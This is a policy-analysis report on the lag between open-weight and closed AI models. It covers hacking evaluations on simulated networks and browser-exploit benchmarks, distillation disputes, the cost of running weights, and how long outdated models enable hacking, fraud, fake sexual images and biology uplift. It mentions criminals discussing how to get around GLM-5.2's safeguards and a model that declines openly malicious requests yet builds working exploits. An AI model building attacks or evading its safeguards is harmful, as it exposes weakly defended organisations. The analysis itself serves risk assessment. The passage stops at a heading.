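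*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) predicted when the lag would disappear by drawing a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero on the date in the title, which was partly a joke. Dborin also looked at 18 of the company's benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was about three months behind, by Raschka's estimate from a related index.

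### Estimates of hacking ability

For decisions about misuse, the lag in hacking ability is more informative than the lag in general ability. AISI published its first analysis of this kind in July 2026, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first of its two types of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

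The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. In the best-documented range, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking ability.

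AISI concluded from these results that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan.

On narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was even larger on the ranges, where a full-length run at advertised prices cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have been different. CAISI found a much smaller difference because it compared DeepSeek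 V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Much of the saving AISI measured therefore probably comes from comparing a new model with an older, larger one.

#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next open model to take the lead in hacking. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, whereas the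 most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months, and any conversion would depend on the threshold. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so it passes a threshold of a single success, as four publicly released closed models had before it. It does not pass a threshold of success in more than half of attempts, which the best closed models passed with six and seven successes out of ten.

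An attacker might not need that reliability. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, someone who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so retrying would be harder on a well-defended network.

#### GLM-5.3

A month after Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 took the lead among open models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind closed models on a version of the ECI built from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 and 165 for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

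This lag looks longer than the one AISI found for GLM-5.2 largely because Barry's estimate appeared in mid-October, after Z.ai had published the GLM-5.3 weights on 25 August. At release, GPT-5.4 was less than six months old and GPT-5.5 was about four months old, so GLM-5.3's lag was within AISI's range of four to seven months.

By mid-October, nearly six months after GPT-5.5's release, no open model had quite matched its score on the hacking index, so the lag behind GPT-5.5 was still growing. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

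*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, uses a threshold instead of a score. It describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the paper reported that similarly capable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3's strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the finding is compatible with the five-point difference on Epoch AI's index, because a model can gain an ability before it performs as well as the first model that had it.

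| Estimate | Open models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
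| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. The two models also scored within about two points of each other on three mathematics benchmarks. But on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. An index made mostly of the easier tests would show hardly any gap between the two models.

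Models also have uneven strengths. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 led every other tested model by a wide margin in a ranking based on people's preferences, but solved about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models lagged closed ones by about seven months.

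PortBench may show a large gap partly because it is private. CAISI wrote the tasks and does not publish them, so developers cannot train on them or keep adjusting a model until its score goes up. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. It says its own index may therefore understate the lag. Task length may also contribute to the PortBench gap, since rewriting a whole program is a longer job than answering an exam question.

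Long jobs are hard for a model that makes occasional mistakes. For example, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from an error, will finish a 20-step task 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, that falls to 36 per cent. A small difference on short tasks can therefore become a large one on a cyber range. Irregular thinks the remaining gap in hacking lies less in basic knowledge than in staying coherent over a long operation, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a result.

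Results also depend on elicitation, the work that testers put into getting the best out of a model. AISI did not tailor its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent in the joint assessment about two weeks later. Differences of this size can change which closed releases an open model outscores, and so change the estimated lag by months.

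Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that developers of closed models may have reached a given level earlier with models they did not release. Counting those models would lengthen the lag. This matters for judging how far ahead the leading laboratories are, but less for studying criminals who have no access to the unreleased models.

CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when it measured their ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. If the safeguards work, an open model four months behind the frontier may be the most capable model a particular attacker can use.

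### What a month of lag is worth

A lag in months does not show how much more the leading closed models can do. One way to convert it uses METR's measure of task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *D* months and open models trail by *L* months, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(*L*/*D*)

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the length of tasks AI models could handle was doubling every seven months. In November 2026, it estimated a doubling about every 3.6 months. A six-month lag is a 1.8-fold gap in task length at the slower pace and a 3.2-fold gap at the faster one. If the best open model could handle four-hour tasks, the best closed model could handle tasks of about seven hours in the slower case and almost 13 in the faster one.

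| Lag | Gap if task length doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 4.7-fold |

The capability gap can therefore grow even when the lag in months holds steady or shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. If hacking ability had followed the two doubling times above, the gap in task length would have grown from 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold over the same period. Nobody has shown that hacking ability follows METR's mostly software-based measure so closely, but a growing gap is plausible. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, which trailed by fewer months than earlier open models, writing that "the months are denser now".

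The estimated gap in task length depends as much on the choice of doubling time as on the choice of lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 uses a doubling time of about four months, which makes a six-month lag a 2.8-fold gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months. It converts this to a 1.74-fold gap using its own estimate that closed models' task lengths double every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would be a 2.3-fold gap.

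Mozilla also estimated that open models' task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in less than a year. But if closed models' task lengths are instead doubling every 3.6 months, closed models are slowly pulling away. Neither trend is precise enough to show which group is now improving faster.

The gap can also change within a few weeks. Mozilla reported a difference of five ECI points on 1 September 2026, smaller than Epoch AI's average of eight. The highest closed score was 169 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174 by 11 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

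When a harm requires a fixed level of capability, the lag in months is roughly how long people have to prepare before open models reach that level. When defenders can use newer closed models against attackers who have open ones, the gap in ability between the models indicates the size of the defenders' advantage.

### Choosing an estimate for a release

A developer considering whether to publish the weights of a leading closed model needs the forward lag, which is *L* in the earlier calculation. Backward lags are the best available guide to it, so the developer has to assume that the next few months will resemble the last few. If defences mature over 12 months from today, increasing the average wait for a substitute from four months to eight raises the added harm from 3*h* to 4.8*h*, which is enough to affect the answer.

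A developer who argues that a release adds little risk should therefore use one of the longer estimates, such as Epoch AI's six months under its stricter rule or CAISI's eight, because a shorter one could make the release look safer than it is. Defenders should plan around the shorter estimates, since they lose more by preparing too late than too early.

The lag behind closed models is much less useful to a company that already builds open ones. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind the closed frontier. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the same index (337 to Ergo's 323), had been available to download for almost four weeks. Ergo therefore had a substitute in general ability on the day it came out, and would have had one even if closed models had been years ahead.

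When a model does lead the open field, the wait that matters is the time until another open model overtakes it. GLM-5.2 led open models in hacking from 16 June 2026. Kimi K3 beat it in the joint assessment, and Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July, 41 days after GLM-5.2 took the lead and about a month before GLM-5.3. In the earlier example of ten extra break-ins a month, a 41-day wait would mean about 13 extra break-ins, compared with 60 for a six-month wait.

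AISI's estimate of four to five months is the closest match for narrow hacking skills. Its estimate of about seven months is more relevant to unaided attacks on whole networks, although it comes from fewer tests. None of these estimates measures how well models could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's science benchmarks are mostly exam-style questions, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A developer worried about biological weapons would have to compare its model directly with existing open ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then estimate how soon a comparable open model would appear, with very little evidence to go on.

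## What makes capabilities spread quickly or slowly

Past lags are a good guide to the next one only while the conditions behind them last. An open-weight substitute requires a developer that can afford the training, knows how to do it and is willing to publish the weights.

### Falling training costs

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, as Toner described, because chips deliver more computing for the money and better methods need less computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model at a given level, from a performance effect, where everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money.

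For illustration, suppose that a model able to find serious software flaws costs $100 million to train today, and that this cost falls sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that better software alone cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability about that fast, and cheaper chips would speed things up further. A developer with a fixed budget can then afford the model after

wait in years = ln(cost today / budget) / ln(6)

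where ln is the natural logarithm. A company with $10 million waits about 15 months, and a research group with $1 million waits about 31. This is the access effect. By the time the company gets there, a leader still spending $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. That is the performance effect, and it lets leaders stay ahead while their old abilities spread.

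On some tasks, though, the leader's advantage disappears. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Later developers could catch up with the best programs because there was almost nothing left to improve.

So far the example assumes that everyone trains their own model. If the leader publishes its weights, the research group gets the capability that day instead of 31 months later. The wait for a substitute therefore depends on how soon any developer is both able and willing to publish, however long the others would have taken to train their own.

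The example also gives longer waits than the roughly two to eight months that researchers have measured. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined. A tenfold gap would mean a 15-month wait in the example. Growing budgets explain some of the difference, because the wait falls to 11 months if the smaller developer's budget doubles every year. Much of the rest is probably due to smaller developers learning from the leaders' methods or from their models' answers.

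### Copying methods

Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others can invest heavily in it with less fear of wasting their money. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. It also estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. At a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency, four months of ordinary progress would explain less than a twofold reduction in computing.

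New methods also help explain why the lag is so uneven. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. On their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the current period of AI agents. They see the catch-up time halving with each period, but that trend rests on three points, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5. The cycle is more useful than the trend for release decisions, because a model built on a method nobody else has worked out will probably go longer without a substitute than one that refines a known method.

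Capabilities spread more slowly when developers keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Many Chinese developers do publish such details. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, estimates that research takes about 80 per cent of the computing used to develop a leading model and the final training run takes the rest. A thorough technical report can therefore save a competitor a lot of money on experiments that would have failed. DeepSeek, for instance, published three of the techniques behind its V3 model, which needed a tenth as much computing as Meta's Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

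But developers need to run experiments even when they can read others' reports. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for research than for final training runs. Even a developer who knew a model's full training method on the day of its release might need three months to train a new model. Leading developers also read the same papers, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

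### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B.

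American companies and officials allege distillation on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described a systematic effort and took its scale since 2024 as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, CyberScoop reports. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to MeriTalk. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

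Chinese officials had already answered this complaint in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. They were right that the technique is standard. LawAI notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

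Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that some Chinese laboratories are abusing access to American models. In his post *The distillation panic*, he calls stopping them important for keeping the American lead, but he doubts how much they gain. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges with Claude too few to matter much.

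His main reason for doubt is how developers now train models. Another model's answers help most early in training, when a model is learning what good reasoning looks like. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for that practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument and adds that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason without any examples from another model, though less efficiently. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* also points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to have been used in training either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

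Most people in this argument have a stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, Lambert builds open ones, and the Zyphra researcher's company distils models itself. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as doubting that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". His view is more telling because it goes against his employer's interest.

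Most of the accusations are about how much data the companies took, but there are doubts about how much that data helped them. Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold. Applying a threefold reduction to the earlier example gives a rough idea of the effect in months.

| Smaller developer's budget (illustrative) | Wait without distillation | Wait with a threefold saving |
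|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15 months | 8 months |
| Doubles every year | 11 months | 6 months |

If the saving is that large, distillation shortens the wait by five to seven months. The whole lag is often no longer than that, so the reduction is substantial, but developers who lost access would still catch up. The saving is probably shrinking as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the work.

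A block on distillation would also affect some developers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they are short of good data, whereas those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that builders of fully open models have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, and suspects that open models may be easier to learn from. If so, developers who lost access to Claude and ChatGPT would still have plenty of teachers.

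### What could lengthen the lag

Lambert thinks that restricting chip sales would slow Chinese developers far more than restricting distillation. Chinese companies build most of the leading open models. American export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit their computing power, although some smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Meanwhile, the leading developers are spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and growing fourfold a year. If a competitor's budget only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would become twentyfold after one year. In the earlier example, that would lengthen the wait without distillation from 11 months to about 14.

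Leading developers could also restrict their best models to themselves or selected customers, so others couldn't distil them. They can use those models to speed up their own research, so their lead could grow even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this effect noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

The September advisory recommended that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities as such defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These defences could affect only future models.

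The lag could change most abruptly if developers stopped publishing their models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba was also leaning toward closed models, while Baidu had switched to an open release with ERNIE 4.5. Z.ai's product director has said the company needs to be open "right now" so that people will use its models, a reason that could disappear once it has enough customers. Governments may also make the decision for developers. Uren reported in July 2026 that the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government was considering export restrictions that could cover open models.

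Only a few companies can build an open model near the frontier, so the wait for a substitute could grow by months if one or two of them stopped releasing weights. Each release from the remaining companies would then add more risk than it does today, even if their models were no more capable.

### When people can use the weights

Downloading a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. The main obstacle is memory, because a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed. In April 2026 the largest open models had about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, those parameters would take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone would take 16 cards.

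In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert roughly estimated what it would take to run a much larger model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so he guessed from its price that it has about 8 trillion parameters. He thought running it would take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be slow. The number of chips is plausible because, at one byte per parameter, the model would need 8,000 gigabytes of memory, and each H100 has 80. Lambert warns against treating the figures as fact, but he argues that far fewer people could run a model like this than could download it.

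Some of the attackers defenders worry about most could afford to pay $10,000 a day for as long as an attack took. The US Justice Department, for example, links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments, or roughly $1 million per break-in. The daily cost would deter a teenager working alone, at least at first.

A cost of $10,000 a day would not deter anyone for long, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming was falling five- to tenfold a year. If that held for a Mythos-sized model's abilities, the daily cost would fall to $1,000 to $2,000 after one year and $100 to $400 after two. Most people paying those lower prices would be using newer, more efficient models rather than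 the original weights.

Many users never need their own hardware, because hosting companies run open models for them and charge by the token. One host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A host can make a new model available to the public within days. Because it controls the hardware, it can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Criminals who want to avoid that supervision have to rent or buy chips themselves.

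Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. The lag may also have grown since then, because the best open models have become so large. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was four to six months behind closed models, so frontier capabilities would take nearly two years to reach a gaming card. Osman's company works on local AI, which if anything gives him a reason to be optimistic.

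A lack of skill also limits how widely models are used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards soon after its release. But a security consultant who described those discussions also said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use the models on a large scale.

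*L* therefore depends on the user's hardware as well as the task. A well-funded group has a substitute as soon as another developer publishes an equally capable model of any size, but someone who has one gaming graphics card and wants to avoid hosting companies has to wait for an equally capable model that fits on that card.

### How one release brings the next one closer

A release can also speed up the arrival of substitutes, an effect the earlier calculation left out. Other developers can train a published model further, distil from it and, if its developer explains how it was made, copy the methods. The Shanghai researchers could train Qwen2.5-72B on o1's answers only because Alibaba had published the Qwen model's weights.

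This changes the added harm in two ways, which the earlier example of ten extra break-ins a month can show. A developer expects an equal open model in six months and so estimates 60 extra break-ins. Suppose, however, that the makers of that second model will learn from the first, and would have needed eight months without it. The release then adds 80 break-ins, because the correct comparison is with a world in which nobody could learn from it. Suppose also that the release brings forward a stronger open model by two months, and that the stronger model allows 20 further break-ins a month. That adds another 40, for a total of 120, twice the original estimate. In symbols,

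added harm = *h* × *L*₀ + *h*₂ × Δ

where *L*₀ is the wait for an equal model if the release never happens, *h*₂ is the further monthly harm from the stronger model, and Δ (delta) is the number of months by which the release brings it forward.

The measured lags come from years in which developers kept publishing and learning from one another, so a developer who uses them for *L*₀ will probably choose a number that is too small.

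Nobody has measured how many months distillation from a released model saves other developers. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's smaller open models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test and 62.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97.3 and 71.5 for R1 itself. Epoch AI calculated that distillation had saved several times the initial training computing on the science questions and far more on the mathematics, but warned against generalising from two tests. If a release gave other open developers a threefold saving in computing that they could not get elsewhere, that would equal about seven months of progress at the sixfold annual rate. The true figure is usually lower because they can also learn from other models. It is likely to be highest for the leading open model,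 which also tends to have the longest wait for a substitute.

A release can also prompt other companies to publish their own model weights. Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its commitment to closed models, and several other Chinese developers opened their models after R1 came out. The influence also reaches the US. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

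Some examples are weaker than they look. GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2, but Z.ai would have had that base even if it had never published the earlier model. The release helped only outsiders, who could then try the same kind of further training. A developer worried about such training could publish a finished model without its base version, training data or detailed methods. Others could still learn from the model's answers, and researchers would lose some of what makes an open model useful to them.

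## Why an outdated model can still do harm

Withholding the base model and training methods makes a release harder to build on, but does not weaken the model people have already downloaded. In the earlier calculation, the harm that one release adds ends when a substitute arrives. The monthly harm itself shrinks only at the rate δ, the pace at which defences improve, regardless of the model's rank. A model that led the open field in June but ranked fifth by December can still do whatever it could do in June against any target that has not changed. How long it stays dangerous depends on how fast its targets change, which varies greatly with the kind of misuse.

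### Hacking

Some software changes within days. According to CAISI, each task in the ExploitBench test gives the model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw. A high score therefore shows that a model can attack people who have not yet installed an existing fix. GLM-5.2 would score about the same on this test in 2030, but hardly anyone will be running those versions of Chrome by then, because the browser updates itself.

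Other targets barely change at all. A hospital may keep a scanner for a decade on software that its maker no longer supports, and a small firm may forget that it owns a server. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the monthly harm falls on targets whose owners fix them within a month on average, and 20 per cent on targets that nobody ever fixes. After *t* months,

monthly harm = *h* × (0.8 × e^(−t) + 0.2)

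The harm drops to about a quarter of its starting level in three months, then levels off at a fifth. If a substitute takes six months to arrive on average, the release adds about 1.9*h*, including 1.2*h* from targets nobody fixes. An analyst who watched only the first three months could easily conclude that the problem was almost over.

An ageing model therefore stops being a threat to well-defended organisations first. The Decoder quotes the UK institute's finding that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. Organisations with such systems are also likely to be the slowest to improve their defences. Refusals would not protect them much in the meantime. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build a working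 attack.

### Fraud

A scam has to fool a person or get past a filter, so how capable a scammer's model must be depends on what people have learned to distrust. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a Brookings Institution collection, describes AI tools that impersonate colleagues and personalise messages on a large scale. Neither requires the newest model, since a model that could write fluent emails three years ago still can.

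A particular scam becomes less effective as banks warn customers about it and email providers learn to recognise the accounts and links behind it. Fraudsters then move on to another story, which an old model can write just as easily. The most dependable defences don't rely on recognising AI writing. A company that confirms every change of bank details by phoning a number it already has will stop a fraudulent request whether a person, an old model or a new one wrote the email. The harm from old models falls as such checks spread, probably over years, although there is little good evidence on how fast.

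Fake voices and videos are a partial exception. Detection software tends to work best on generators its makers have studied, so the output of a well-known old model is probably easier to catch. But this doesn't help someone who gets a fake call on an ordinary phone with no detector.

Qi Haotian, responding to Chan in the same collection, argues that the most serious risks tend to come less from the most advanced capabilities than from networks of people who exploit fragmented governance. In fraud, for example, a gang with a mediocre model and accomplices in several countries may do more damage than a lone criminal with the best model available.

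### Sexual images made without consent

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained useful for making fake pictures of real people long after better models came out, because the person only has to be recognisable. Image models had reached that standard by the end of 2022. The people depicted cannot update anything to protect themselves, and an old model works as well on a new photograph as on one from the year the model was released.

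Any decline has to come from the law and the companies that host models and images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the victim. Removal limits how far the image spreads, whichever model made it, but does not affect copies that people share privately.

### Trials with novices in biology

If a model released in 2026 can help someone cause an outbreak, it will probably still be able to in 2030. The biology of a known virus doesn't change when a better model comes out. Vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on DNA orders could reduce the danger, but they take years to build. Researchers have tried to measure whether models provide this kind of help, and studies done at a desk have had very different results from those done in a laboratory.

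Models already look like experts on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use that knowledge. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, each with either AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

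Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the comparison favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people could get more from the same models as they learn to use them well.

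The laboratory results were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

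Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Models seemed to help with growing cells, which 68.8 per cent of people with models and 55.3 per cent of those without managed, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of people who reached a given step was higher with models for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

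That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the odds. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

The physical work was an obvious obstacle. Novices had to keep cultures free of contamination, judge by eye whether cells were healthy, and carry out long procedures over several days. People may learn these skills better by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain the materials themselves, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

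#### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

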